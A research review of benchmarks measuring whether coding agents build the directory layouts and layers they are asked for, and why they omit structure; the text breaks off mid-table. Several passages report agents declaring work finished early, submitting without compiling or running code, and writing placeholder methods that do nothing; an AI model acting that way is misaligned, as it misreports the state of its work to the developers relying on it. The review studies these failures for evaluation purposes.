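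A program that fits in one reply is usually a single file, with almost no directory layout. It can test whether a model follows naming rules and bans on libraries, but not whether it would create `tests/integration` or keep database queries out of `src/routes`. Low scores on short programs also don't prove that agents misplace files. In the larger projects of Wen and colleagues, models followed isolated rules about file paths almost perfectly but had much more trouble keeping names and programming style consistent across the project.

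## What happens when a whole project must follow a set structure?

*Constraint decay*, which Dente and colleagues posted in May 2026 and presented that October at COLM, a conference on language models, tests whole projects rather than single-file programs. Their agents built the same web service under growing lists of constraints. The services worked less well as the lists grew, but the agents mostly kept the requested structure. The title could suggest otherwise.

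### One web service, ten sets of constraints

Every from-scratch task was to write a server that implements Conduit, a public example application with users, articles, comments, tags and profiles. Each prompt began with the same interface specification, which is about 500 lines long and defines 19 endpoints.

Dente and colleagues then varied three more requirements. Under the architecture requirement, the code must have four layers (routes, services, repositories and models), each in its own directory and depending only on the layer below. The database requirement specifies either SQLite, which keeps its data in a file, or PostgreSQL, which runs as a separate server. The mapper requirement specifies which object-relational mapper (ORM) to use, a library that lets a program treat database rows as objects.

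An ORM needs a database, so these requirements combine in ten ways. The researchers paired each combination with eight web frameworks (libraries that handle requests and responses) to make 80 tasks. They labelled each task L0 to L3 by how many of the three requirements applied. One of the three combinations at L1, two of the four at L2 and both at L3 include the layer requirement.

GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-Coder-Next, Qwen3-235B and Devstral-Small attempted all 80 tasks. The researchers ran MiniMax-M2.5, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.2 on only 16 of the tasks to save money. All seven models are older than the leading models of December 2026.

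After each run, the researchers copied the agent's changes into a clean environment, started the server and sent it 32 requests in a fixed order, checking the responses with 291 assertions. Later requests depend on what earlier ones created, such as a login token or an article's address, so one early fault can cause many assertions to fail.

Three scripts, which the paper calls verifiers, then read the code that the agent had written:

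- The architecture verifier recognises each layer by a list of common directory names. It passes a project if at least three of the four layers have their own directory and no file imports from a layer above its own.
- The database verifier looks for signs of the requested database, such as the library that connects to it, and rejects code that also shows signs of the other one.
- The ORM verifier looks only for the requested library. It would pass a program that imports the library but writes its own database queries.

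If a run failed any verifier that applied, its assertion score became zero.

The architecture verifier is looser than the prompt. The prompt allows only services to access stored data, but a route that imports a repository directly would pass the verifier because that import goes down through the layers. A lending service with `src/views` in place of `src/routes` would also pass because the verifier accepts either name, but it would fail a comparison with the ten-path manifest.

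The prompt also listed how the researchers would assess the result: installing packages, starting the server, and running a health check and the test suite. It did not mention the verifiers, so agents were told that tests would check the behaviour but not that anything would check the layers.

### What the constraints cost

The table shows the share of assertions passed by the eight configurations (each a model in a particular agent framework) that passed more than half at L0. The last column gives the L3 score without the penalty for failing a verifier.

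| Model | Agent framework | Tasks | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | L3, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | OpenHands | 16 | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Mini-SWE-Agent | 16 | 88.6% | 92.5% | 66.8% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Mini-SWE-Agent | 80 | 86.4% | 66.4% | 52.6% | 46.1% | 48.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Mini-SWE-Agent | 16 | 85.4% | 70.9% | 62.9% | 53.7% | 53.7% |
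| GPT-5.2 | Mini-SWE-Agent | 16 | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | OpenHands | 80 | 73.0% | 51.7% | 42.7% | 27.6% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | OpenHands | 80 | 65.8% | 63.2% | 56.7% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Mini-SWE-Agent | 80 | 51.7% | 46.8% | 27.1% | 23.7% | 25.1% |

These configurations lost 30 percentage points on average from L0 to L3. Weaker configurations started lower, so they had less room to fall. For example, Qwen3-235B in OpenHands fell from 26.2% to 0.8%.

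The decline isn't steady in every row. GPT-5.2's score rose from 27.1% at L2 to 48.0% at L3, a step that adds only the ORM in the 16-task set. Dente and colleagues suggest that naming an ORM made the intended way of accessing data clearer to this model. L1 in the same set adds only the layers. MiniMax-M2.5 scored slightly higher with them than without, while GPT-5.2 lost 29 points. Each of these scores covers only four tasks, so a single rise or fall may be due to chance.

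The smaller set of 16 tasks may also exaggerate the decline. The four configurations in the table that attempted all 80 tasks lost an average of 32 points on the full set, but 43 on those 16 alone. One likely reason is that the smaller set always uses PostgreSQL, which lowers scores more than the other database does. The 30-point average mixes results from both sets.

Dente and colleagues measured the effect of each requirement by comparing pairs of tasks that differed only in that requirement. Requiring the layers lowered the assertion score by 9.1 points on average. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered it by 19.3 points, and requiring SQLite lowered it by 14.3. The effects of the two ORMs, 1.5 and 0.6 points, were too small to distinguish from zero.

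The database requirement thus explains more of the decline than the instructions about where code goes. It also changes what the agent has to build, because without it a server could keep its articles in memory, and the agent would have no tables to create or queries to get wrong. Average output per run roughly doubled between L0 and L3, from about 13,000 tokens to 26,000, so there was more code that could contain mistakes.

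Even the best agents rarely passed every assertion. At L3, MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands passed 78.6% of assertions, but only 8.3% of its runs passed all of them.

### The web framework mattered more than the layers

Dente and colleagues compared the eight web frameworks using three of the four models that attempted all 80 tasks. Averaged over those three models and all constraint levels, agents passed about half the assertions with Express (51.4%), Koa (50.7%) and Flask (49.3%). They passed about a quarter with Django (25.4%) and FastAPI (24.2%), and 18.5% with Hono. The 33-point gap between Express and Hono is more than three times the average drop from requiring the layers.

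Dente and colleagues attribute much of this to hidden conventions. In Express or Flask, a programmer writes most of the setup explicitly. Django finds some parts of a program automatically if they follow its conventions, and FastAPI checks incoming data against the types declared in the code. Hono was built for another environment and needs an adapter to run on an ordinary server. An agent that misses such a requirement can write reasonable code that fails.

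However, the ranking depends on the model. In Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next passed 63.1% of assertions with FastAPI, while GPT-5-mini passed 21.4%. The averages also combine tasks with and without required layers, so they can't show whether Django's own conventions conflict with a developer's chosen directories.

### Most agents kept the structure

The verifiers rarely turned a good behaviour score into a zero, so agents did not often ignore the layers. Without this penalty, the average decline from L0 to L3 shrinks only from 30 points to 28. At L3, half of the configurations in the table lost nothing to the penalty. Qwen3-Coder-Next in OpenHands lost the largest share of its score, dropping from 30.0% to 27.6%.

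Dente and colleagues found a similar result when they analyzed failed runs by two models in Mini-SWE-Agent. They had GPT-5.2 assign a main cause to each failure based on the end of the agent's session, the test results, the server logs and the verifiers' output.

| Main cause | Qwen3-Coder-Next (194 failed runs) | MiniMax-M2.5 (28 failed runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 70.6% | 71.4% |
| Server did not start | 12.4% | 21.4% |
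| Incomplete implementation | 9.3% | 3.6% |
| Wrong data format | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Agent stuck in a loop | 3.1% | 0% |
| Constraint violation | 1.0% | 0% |

For Qwen3-Coder-Next, 1.0% is two runs. Almost half of its logic errors involved data: 25.5% were queries that ran but returned the wrong results, and 21.2% were crashes in the database or ORM code. Another 22.6% were login faults, mostly caused by the server misreading the token that identifies a user. Half of MiniMax-M2.5's logic errors occurred because the web framework Fastify rejects a certain kind of request if its body is empty.

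These results probably understate how often agents broke the structure. Each failed run is listed under only one main cause, so a run with both a faulty query and a missing layer could appear only as a logic error. The penalty also removes few points from a program that already fails nearly every test. In Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen3-235B passed 2.9% of assertions at L3 before the penalty, so the penalty could not have lowered its score by more than 2.9 points. It removed about a fifth of that score, a larger share than for any configuration in the table of scores, which suggests weaker models break the structure more often.

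The evidence therefore supports only the claim that the more capable agents usually produced a recognisable version of the layers, with imports in permitted directions, even though the prompt did not mention a structural check. A project can meet that standard and still lack several of the paths a developer listed.

### Adding features to layered code

For the 20 tasks in existing projects, Dente and colleagues removed features such as comments or profiles from five public implementations of Conduit. Each removal deleted between 161 and 2,604 lines from 2 to 46 files, and the agent had to restore the missing behaviour.

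GPT-5.2 did best in both agent frameworks, passing every test in 50% of its runs in Mini-SWE-Agent and 55% in OpenHands. GPT-5-mini's success rate depended heavily on the framework, at 15.0% in Mini-SWE-Agent and 48.3% in OpenHands. MiniMax-M2.5 passed every test in 46.7% of its runs in Mini-SWE-Agent and 38.3% in OpenHands, and Qwen3-Coder-Next did so in less than 17% of its runs in either framework.

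These results show that agents also struggle outside the artificial setting of an empty directory. They reveal little about structure, because Dente and colleagues did not run the verifiers on these tasks. An agent could have put the database query for comments straight into a route and still succeeded. They also had no version of the tasks with loosely organised code, so they could not isolate how much of the difficulty came from the layers, as they acknowledge.

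### Missing and empty parts in *RealBench*

Omissions are much more common in *RealBench*, which gives models a far more detailed design. It contains 61 Python repositories, all created after November 2024, which reduces the chance that models saw them in training. For each one, the prompt includes a description of what the software does and two diagrams in JSON. The package diagram shows the modules (units of code that other code can import) and the dependencies between them. The class diagram lists the classes and their attributes, methods and relationships.

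The six models are GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, all from 2025 or earlier. They wrote code without running it, unlike the agents in *Constraint decay*. The table shows their average results when they wrote the project one file at a time. "Parts" are the classes, functions and methods in the design.

| Lines in the original | Parts present | Parts that ran | Tests passed |
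|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 95.7% | 82.3% | 21.8% |
| 500 to 1,000 | 83.9% | 43.1% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 74.8% | 42.7% | 23.9% |
| Over 2,000 | 78.4% | 38.2% | 13.4% |

For the largest projects, the models left out more than a fifth of the parts, and fewer than half of the parts ran. Qwen3-235B produced only 38% of the parts when it had to write one of these projects in a single reply, and 78% when it wrote file by file. GPT-4o produced about 90% either way.

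In the examples in *RealBench*, models depart from the design in several ways. In one project, the model omitted the required function `directory_to_markdown` and wrote three functions that were not in the design, including `generate_markdown_structure` and `write_markdown_file`. Judging by their names, these may do much of the same work, but any code that calls `directory_to_markdown` would fail.

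Another model wrote a class called `AutonomousNavigation` with methods to calculate a direction, move and detect arrival. Each method contained only `pass`, the Python statement that does nothing.

Other projects had the required parts but connected them incorrectly. In one, two modules imported each other, so the program could not start. When their context also included related files they had already written, the models often merged that code with the new code into one module, which violated the design. *RealBench* also reports poor separation between layers, and suggests that models may read "module" as a physical file when the design means a logical unit.

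The paper does not report how many parts were empty or misplaced. Among the errors it reports from failed tests, 54.3% were wrong results, 14.3% were mismatched types or arguments, and 9.1% were faulty syntax or indentation. Wrong results could come from empty functions as well as faulty logic, so the 54.3% may include both.

*RealBench* also tested the models without the class diagrams. When the models wrote file by file, the average share of parts present fell from 83% with the diagrams to 46% without them. The models no longer had the full list of names they were expected to use, so the drop does not mean they followed instructions less closely. A benchmark that compares a project with a hidden original can count a part as omitted even when the model was never told to include it.

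### Applications that cannot start

In *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated projects that failed at startup from those that failed later. They asked 16 models to recreate 38 public Python projects, each in a single pass. Each prompt gave a short description and the modules and packages the project had to expose. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed 43.9% of the functional tests on average.

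Pan and colleagues examined 446 generated repositories and more than 4,500 test logs, and assigned each failed case to one main category. In 17.2% of cases, the software could not build, import or load the project for testing. In the other 82.8%, the tests ran, but the program gave the wrong results, crashed or took too long. They do not give an overall breakdown of this larger group.

Only some of the 17.2% reflects missing structure, because the category also covers missing external packages and malformed code. In one clear case of missing structure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a version of Celery, a tool for running background jobs, that imported `celery.utils.threads`. The model never created that module, so the test program stopped before running any tests.

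Omissions can appear in the larger group too. In a version of the mapping library Folium, GPT-4o left out the `add_to` method, which lets users attach one element to another. Python does not look for a method until the program calls it, so the project loaded normally and crashed later. Pan and colleagues classify this as a quality failure at runtime, although a missing method caused it. The 17.2% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often models leave out requested code.

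Pan and colleagues also show how much a mismatch in layout can lower a behaviour score. On a project called Stegano, GPT-5.2 passed 16.7% of the tests without the list of modules and packages and 66.7% with it. Most of the difference came from module paths and entry points that did not match those in the tests. This is only one project, but it suggests that some apparent failures of behaviour occur because the model guessed an unstated structure incorrectly.

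### Project benchmarks from the second half of 2026

*The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most direct recent measurement of layout. An agent using Qwen3.8-Flash-Next rebuilt 29 Python libraries from scratch. It always received a statement of the library's purpose, 30% of the tests, and a list of the modules, classes and functions that the tests import. In half of the conditions, it also received requirements and an architecture document, which another model had written after analysing the original code.

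The agent built 70% of the modules that these documents named, compared with 58% when it had not seen them. Sas and colleagues compared the new layout with the original by calculating an F1 score for the modules that the list of imports had not revealed. The documents raised this score from 0.54 to 0.63, mainly because the agent created more of the original modules. The share of hidden tests passed rose only from 33.7% to 35.8%, which could be due to chance.

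Three in ten of the named modules were still missing, but not necessarily because the agent failed to follow instructions. The agent used all 1,000 permitted steps in 69% of runs, so it may not have reached every module. The documents were also imperfect. In a larger sample, a model judge rated documents from the same two generators only 2.4 and 3.0 out of 5 for correctness.

In this study, a more detailed design brought the structure closer to the original with no measurable loss of function, whereas requiring layers in *Constraint decay* led to a nine-point loss. The two results are compatible because the documents in this study described a design that had already worked for the same library, while *Constraint decay* imposed one general pattern on eight web frameworks. The statistical uncertainty in the newer study also allows for a loss of up to two points.

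Canedo gave six models the same design in five formats and scored structure automatically in 90 trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 scored 97% to 100% in every format. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 71% when the design was in ordinary prose, and implemented only a third of the 25 required routes. It reached 100% on both measures when the design was written as TypeScript interfaces.

The high scores are weak evidence of exact compliance, because the file layout counts for only a tenth of the total. In three further trials, Sonnet 4.6 received no architecture and still scored 96.8%. None of those programs contained the event channel at the centre of the design, and a model judge gave them 3 out of 10 for following the architecture. Canedo also observed that services ended up in a `src/services` directory more consistently when the design was in a structured format than when it was in prose.

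*ICAE-Bench* compares a generated repository with a reference in other ways, such as the ratio of their file counts and the similarity of their class, method and package names. These measures can reveal a project that is far too small, but a project can differ from the reference and still follow the required structure.

None of these benchmarks covers the strongest models. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them in October on 17 projects that agents had to build from an empty directory. GPT-6 Astra in the agent framework Codex passed every hidden test for 15 projects, and Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode did so for 14. In each of their five failed runs, the agent still passed at least 94% of the tests.

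This is a large improvement in working behaviour over the models in the older studies, although the tasks differ. But Yang and colleagues fixed only the public interface and left the internal organisation to the agent, so their tasks are closest to L0. It is not known whether GPT-6 Astra would still complete 15 projects if it had to follow a prescribed set of layers.

*Zero2Repo* tests one required path. The agent has to create a marker file to submit its work, and finishing the session normally does not count as submitting. In 19 of 306 runs, the session ended without that file. All 19 runs used Qwen3.8 Max, Hy4 Preview, Step 5 Preview or Seed 2.1 Turbo. The GPT-6, Claude and Gemini models had no such failures. Some of the 19 sessions may have ended before the project was ready, so a missing file does not show that the agent forgot the instruction.

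### Three different outcomes

Developers may describe all of these failures by saying that the model "didn't follow the structure", but they need different checks. The lending service could fail in any of these ways:

| Outcome | Example | Comparison with the manifest | Behaviour tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure omitted | `src/repositories` is missing, and routes query the database themselves | Fails | May pass |
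| Structure present but hollow | `src/repositories` contains functions with only `pass` in them | Passes | Fail if they use those functions |
| Structure kept at the cost of function | All the layers contain real code, but a query lists returned books as still on loan | Passes | Fail |

Hollow structure, where the requested code exists but is only a placeholder, is harder to count than omissions such as the missing functions in *RealBench* and the missing Celery module. The `AutonomousNavigation` class shows that it happens, but neither *RealBench* nor Pan and colleagues report how often. A parser can find functions that contain only `pass`, but it can't easily determine whether a function that always returns an empty list is a placeholder, because an empty list might be the correct answer for a library with no loans.

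*Constraint decay* provides the best evidence that generated programs can follow a required structure but work less well as a result. Its paired comparisons hold the interface, web framework and other requirements fixed, so the average loss of nine points is good evidence that the layer requirement itself caused the decline. A faulty query alone would not be good evidence, because the agent might have made the same mistake in a single-file program. To find out, the developer would have to run the task several times with each structure.

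## Why do models leave out structure they were asked for?

A missing `migrations` directory looks the same whatever caused the omission. The agent may have fallen back on a habit, ended its session too soon, lost track of a long list or treated the list as a suggestion. Its training may never have rewarded following requested layouts, and reasoning before it acts may help or hurt. Researchers have tested some of these explanations in controlled experiments, but mostly on ordinary text, so applying the results to directories usually requires extrapolation.

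### Habits from training

A model's output follows patterns in its training, so a prompt that doesn't mention layout reveals the model's default. *Evaluating LLM-Based 0-to-1 Software Generation* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this default on 94 command-line tools. Each prompt gave the tool's purpose, its help text and an example of each kind of command, but didn't describe any files or directories. Each of seven models built every tool from an empty workspace, once in OpenHands and once in Mini-SWE-Agent.

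The median number of files was between one and three for every model, while the human-written originals varied much more. GPT-5.4 never exceeded 16 files and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never exceeded 10. Other models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax-M2.5, sometimes left hundreds of files, up to 1,629. Those totals came from packages the agents had installed in the workspace, not from code they had written.

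Short sessions don't explain the low median file counts. In Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5.4 averaged about 2 steps per tool and MiniMax-M2.5 averaged 68, yet both usually wrote very few files. The size of the tools may be part of the reason, since 40 of the 94 original tools had at most 1,500 lines.

Hu and colleagues suggest that agents use few files because this reduces import errors and keeps the whole program within the context window. They did not test whether varying the risk of import errors or the size of the window changes the number of files. Another possible reason is that the models' training data contained many single-file scripts.

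The study shows what models do by default, but not whether they still do it when asked for something else. The more capable agents that Dente and colleagues tested usually produced the four layers when the prompt asked for them, so a prompt can override a default. But the models in *CodeIF* often used `if` statements even when these were explicitly banned. Defaults should therefore matter most when a request departs from common practice. A developer could test this on the lending service by asking for `src/repositories` in half of the runs and an unusual name, such as `src/ledgers`, in the rest. If defaults matter, agents would fail to use the unusual name more often.

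Some of Hu and colleagues' runs produced no valid files, for reasons unrelated to habit. In most of these, the agent wrote to an invented path outside the workspace or a safety filter ended the session. In either case, a manifest check would report all ten lending paths missing.

### Rewards that ignore layout

Developers can train a model by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several responses to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. If the program only tests behaviour, a working lending service in a single `main.py` earns the same reward as one with all ten paths.

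Some test-based scores ignore parts of the layout by design. *NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) gave agents documents describing 104 Python libraries, including each library's directory layout, and scored the results with the original libraries' tests. Some build files required a `README.md` or a licence, but the researchers removed those checks or supplied the files themselves because they wanted to measure only whether the software worked. A model trained on such a score could omit `README.md` without losing points.

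IFBench provides the best evidence that models learn some kinds of constraint and not others. Pyatkin and colleagues built this benchmark in July 2025 from 58 new types of constraint. Its 300 prompts combine real user requests with these constraints, which cover counting, ratios, words, sentences, formatting and copying. One requires a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Tülu 3 8B, an open model, scored 82.4 on IFEval but 28.9 on IFBench.

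Part of that gap reflects difficulty, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose challenging constraints. Their training experiments better isolate the effect of familiarity. In one, they trained a model on the same constraint templates as the test but with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. This model consistently scored lower than one trained on the test's range. In another, they varied how many of IFEval's templates the training included. Using all of them gave the best IFEval score but made less difference to IFBench.

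Training on a wider variety of constraints helped models follow unfamiliar ones. Pyatkin and colleagues combined IFEval's 25 types with 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench, and rewarded the model for each constraint it met. This raised Tülu 3 8B's IFBench score to about 45 and improved its IFEval score. Qwen2.5 7B, trained from its base version, reached 87.8 on IFEval and about 54 on IFBench.

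The training that produced this gain also lowered Tülu 3 8B's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, from 34.5 to 21.3. In one example, a user asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices and required certain words in the answer. The trained model kept repeating the required words in bold and never solved the problem. Adding a reward for general quality brought the AlpacaEval score back to 31.6, but the IFBench score then reached only 30.

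These experiments show that training on particular constraints affects which constraints a model follows. They don't show that test-based rewards cause missing directories, because every constraint concerned text. To test that directly, researchers could train two copies of a coding model on the same projects, rewarding one only for passing tests and the other also for matching a manifest. They could then compare the copies on layouts that neither had seen. If only the second reliably created the requested paths, the difference in rewards would be the cause.

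### The number of instructions

A prompt may contain more instructions than the model can follow at once. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words. A program then searched each report for the exact words. The table shows the average share of the words that each model included over five runs.

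| Model | 10 words | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 98.0% | 94.4% | 77.2% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 82.8% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 54.4% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

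Accuracy fell in three different patterns as the word lists grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stayed close to perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined. GPT-4.1 declined at a fairly steady rate, while GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout fell steeply at first and then levelled off. On longer lists, models increasingly left words out instead of using a near miss, such as "accountable" for "accountability". At 500 words, Llama 4 Scout made about 35 omissions for every near miss, and GPT-4.1 made about five.

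Newer models do much better on this test. The monitoring company Arize repeated it in May 2026 and published the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three of the original models produced curves similar to those from 2025, but the 2026 models included all 500 words, so Arize had to extend the list. GPT-5.5 generally maintained 99% accuracy up to 5,000 words. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at around 750 and left out nearly half at 2,000.

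A list of ten paths is short by comparison, but including a word is an unusually easy instruction. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, published in August 2026, Vasileva gave 15 models between 1 and 12 constraints drawn from 36 types. The best model was again GPT-5.5, yet it met all the constraints less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three constraints or fewer. On average, each extra constraint reduced the share of individual constraints met to about 92% of its previous value.

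The kind of constraint mattered as well as the number. Models included required words 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, and did equally well when the only constraint was a minimum number of words per sentence. Across all the lists, they included the required words 80% of the time but met the sentence minimum only 53% of the time. Every sentence has to meet that minimum, while a required word needs to appear only once.

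In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) found a related effect with GPT-4o mini. The model had to replace words in a meaningless text, with each rule specifying one word and its replacement. It could follow 37 or 38 rules with 95% of its replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when the rules applied to every word in the text.

Code shows a similar but less consistent pattern. Harada and colleagues tested GPT-4o with one rule at a time. It always added a licence notice, but it kept to the maximum line length in 87% of programs and to the rule on variable-name length in 79%. However, it always followed the indentation rule, even though indentation matters throughout a program.

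If paths behave like required words, a strong 2026 model should rarely omit a path from a list of ten just because the list is long. Dependency rules are more like the rule about sentences, because a single import in any file can break them. This fits the gap Wen and colleagues found between isolated path rules and project-wide consistency. The comparison between words and paths is still an inference, since creating a file in a long session takes more than writing a word.

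### The position of instructions

Jaroslawicz and colleagues also compared the models' error rates in the last third of each list with those in the first third. With short lists, position made almost no difference. The bias towards earlier words generally peaked in lists of 150 to 200 words, then weakened as models began to miss words throughout the list. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was 3.4 times as high in the last third as in the first with 100 words, but only 1.6 times as high with 500.

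Other experiments give little reason to expect models to omit the last of ten paths more often than the rest. Vasileva shuffled the constraints in every prompt and found almost no relationship between a constraint's position and whether the model followed it. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested five positions in the files that give coding agents standing instructions and also detected no effect, though its data could not rule out a small one.

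Where the whole list of rules appears may matter more. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of rules from 10 to 160, their format, and whether they appeared in the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) or the user's message. According to Kutomanov's review of the field, placement mattered at least as much as format, but the better placement differed between models. The number of rules mattered most. By 80 rules, almost every response from each of the five models broke at least one.

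Models can also omit requirements because they were given much earlier in the conversation. Kutomanov describes an experiment in which formatting requirements accumulated over conversations of up to 20 turns. Repeating all of them at the end raised the share that models met by 22 percentage points on average, so the models could meet many of the requirements but failed to apply them when they were scattered through earlier text. This is good experimental evidence for what developers call forgetting, although the experiment again tested text rather than files.

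### Long tasks and early stopping

An agent that builds a whole project has to keep working until every part exists. In *NL2Repo-Bench*, many agents stopped before the project was complete, even though they had no limit on turns. The task documents averaged about 18,800 tokens, and the conversation that followed could add roughly 90,000 more.

Ding, Long and colleagues counted two kinds of session ending. In an early stop, the agent declared the work finished within 100 turns. In a non-finish, it never declared the work finished, usually because it stopped to wait for a user's reply or ran out of time.

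| Model in OpenHands | Early stop | Non-finish | Average turns | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 181 | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 78 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 70 | 13.8% |

GPT-5 sessions often ended with a project only partly set up because the model stopped for confirmation and nobody was there to give it. A developer could have typed "yes", so this is partly a mismatch between the model and the test. The early-stop figure also counts every finish within 100 turns as premature, even though an agent might complete a small library in that time.

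A further experiment confirms that agents produce less working software in short sessions. When the researchers raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's limit from 50 rounds to 200, its code passed steadily more tests, but raising the limit further helped little. They did not count the files present at each limit, but missing files did cause some of the failures. Agents sometimes left out `__init__.py`, which marks a directory as a Python package, so the tests could not import otherwise sound code.

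Models from the same company differ in how readily they stop early. Claude Sonnet 4 hardly ever stopped early in *NL2Repo-Bench*, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 often submitted its command-line tools as soon as it had written the initial code. In several Go projects, it never tried to compile the program. Only 45% of its tools could be installed, compared with 93% for Kimi-k2.5, which usually ran more checks before submitting.

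Scores on whole projects have risen since then. The best result in the original *NL2Repo-Bench* tests was 40.2%. In November 2026, *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) listed 75.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 56.8% for GPT-5.6-sol, compared with 21.7% for GPT-5 a year earlier. We can't tell from test scores alone how much of the gain came from agents that kept working longer.

When the required output is long, an agent could also create a file but put only placeholder code in it. *NL2Repo-Bench* did not count placeholder code, so its results don't show how often this happens. Hu and colleagues found that in 6.7% of runs, the generated tool ran without an error but had no effect, like a file-deletion tool that deleted nothing. Placeholder functions could cause this, but so could an ordinary bug.

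Skipping work and doing it badly seem to be separate problems. *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models*, a thesis from Emory University, tested models on up to 300 questions that they had to work through in a required order. Better-structured prompts raised the share of steps they attempted from about 21% to 90%, but accuracy rose only from about 2% to 22%. Similarly, a developer who gets an agent to create all the requested directories may still find poor code inside them.

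### Whether reasoning helps

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This lets a model go through the requested paths one by one, but it also uses up tokens and can lead the model to conclude wrongly that the work is complete.

Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that reasoning models generally included more of the required words. Differences between models don't isolate the effect of reasoning, but the paper's detailed results include two Claude models with reasoning off and on, and o3 at medium and high reasoning effort.

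| Model | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, off → on | 94.6% → 81.8% | 67.9% → 81.5% | 44.6% → 52.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, off → on | 94.4% → 94.8% | 77.2% → 80.0% | 42.9% → 39.9% |
| o3, medium → high | 98.4% → 98.2% | 91.8% → 97.8% | 51.6% → 62.8% |

More reasoning helped all three models with lists of 250 words, and two of them with lists of 500. Claude Opus 4's score dropped with 100 words, but its five runs varied so much that one or two very bad ones could account for the drop. With shorter lists, most models were already close to perfect and had little to gain.

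Vasileva tested whether planning helps by comparing a prompt that told three models to write a plan before answering with an equally long prompt that didn't. Planning made no consistent difference. GPT-5.5's chance of meeting every constraint fell below half at seven constraints with a plan and at eight without one. Claude 4.7 Opus and GPT-5.5 always wrote the plan when asked, so ignoring the request doesn't explain their results.

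Reasoning can also use up the space for the answer. When Arize gave Gemini 3.1 Pro more than 5,000 words to include in a report, the model sometimes used its entire output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or none of the report. A request for ten paths is unlikely to cause this by itself, but a long project might.

Qwen3-Thinking passed fewer tests in *NL2Repo-Bench* than its non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen3-Instruct (13.8% against 17.9%), and averaged 70 turns against 213. It never used the framework's task-tracking tool. Ding, Long and colleagues hypothesize that the model concluded in its reasoning that the code was correct, and so didn't run it. The two models were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

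These results suggest that reasoning helps a model keep track of many simple items in one response but doesn't ensure that an agent checks its files. An agent that concludes `migrations` exists can confirm it only by checking the disk.

### A directory tree read as an illustration

Developers often specify a layout by drawing a directory tree. Software documentation contains many such trees, and many are only examples. The tree in the Python Packaging User Guide shows one way to arrange a package. A model could therefore treat a requested tree as a rough guide to the kind of project the developer wants, and leave out the parts that seem unnecessary.

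This explanation is plausible but rests on inference. Canedo's results are compatible with it, since Gemini 2.5 Flash followed a design much better when it came as TypeScript interfaces instead of prose. But interfaces are also more precise than prose, which could have contributed to the improvement. *NL2Repo-Bench* has a similar limitation. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 could see the tests while it worked, its average score rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, and the number of libraries that passed every test rose from 3 to 18. The visible tests clarified what the documents required, but they also let the agent find and fix its own bugs.

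To separate ambiguity from forgetting, an experimenter could run the lending task in three versions that differ only in how they present the tree.

| Version of the prompt | Expected result if the tree is ambiguous | Expected result if the model forgets it |
|---|---|---|
| A tree with no comment | Paths often missing | Paths often missing |
| The same tree with "every path below must exist" | Paths mostly present | Paths still often missing |
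| The tree with no comment, which the framework shows again late in the session | Paths still often missing | Paths mostly present |

These predictions are imperfect because a sentence saying the paths are mandatory may make the tree more memorable as well as clearer, and showing the tree twice may suggest that it is mandatory. A fourth version could label the tree "for illustration only". If agents omit as many paths with that label as with the uncommented tree, they were probably already treating the uncommented tree as an illustration.

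### Finding the cause of one missing directory

Suppose the finished lending service is missing one of its ten paths, the `migrations` directory. The developer should first check that the agent really omitted it, since Git doesn't track empty directories. If the agent did omit it, each explanation predicts a different result.

| Possible cause | What to change or inspect | Result that would support it |
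|---|---|---|
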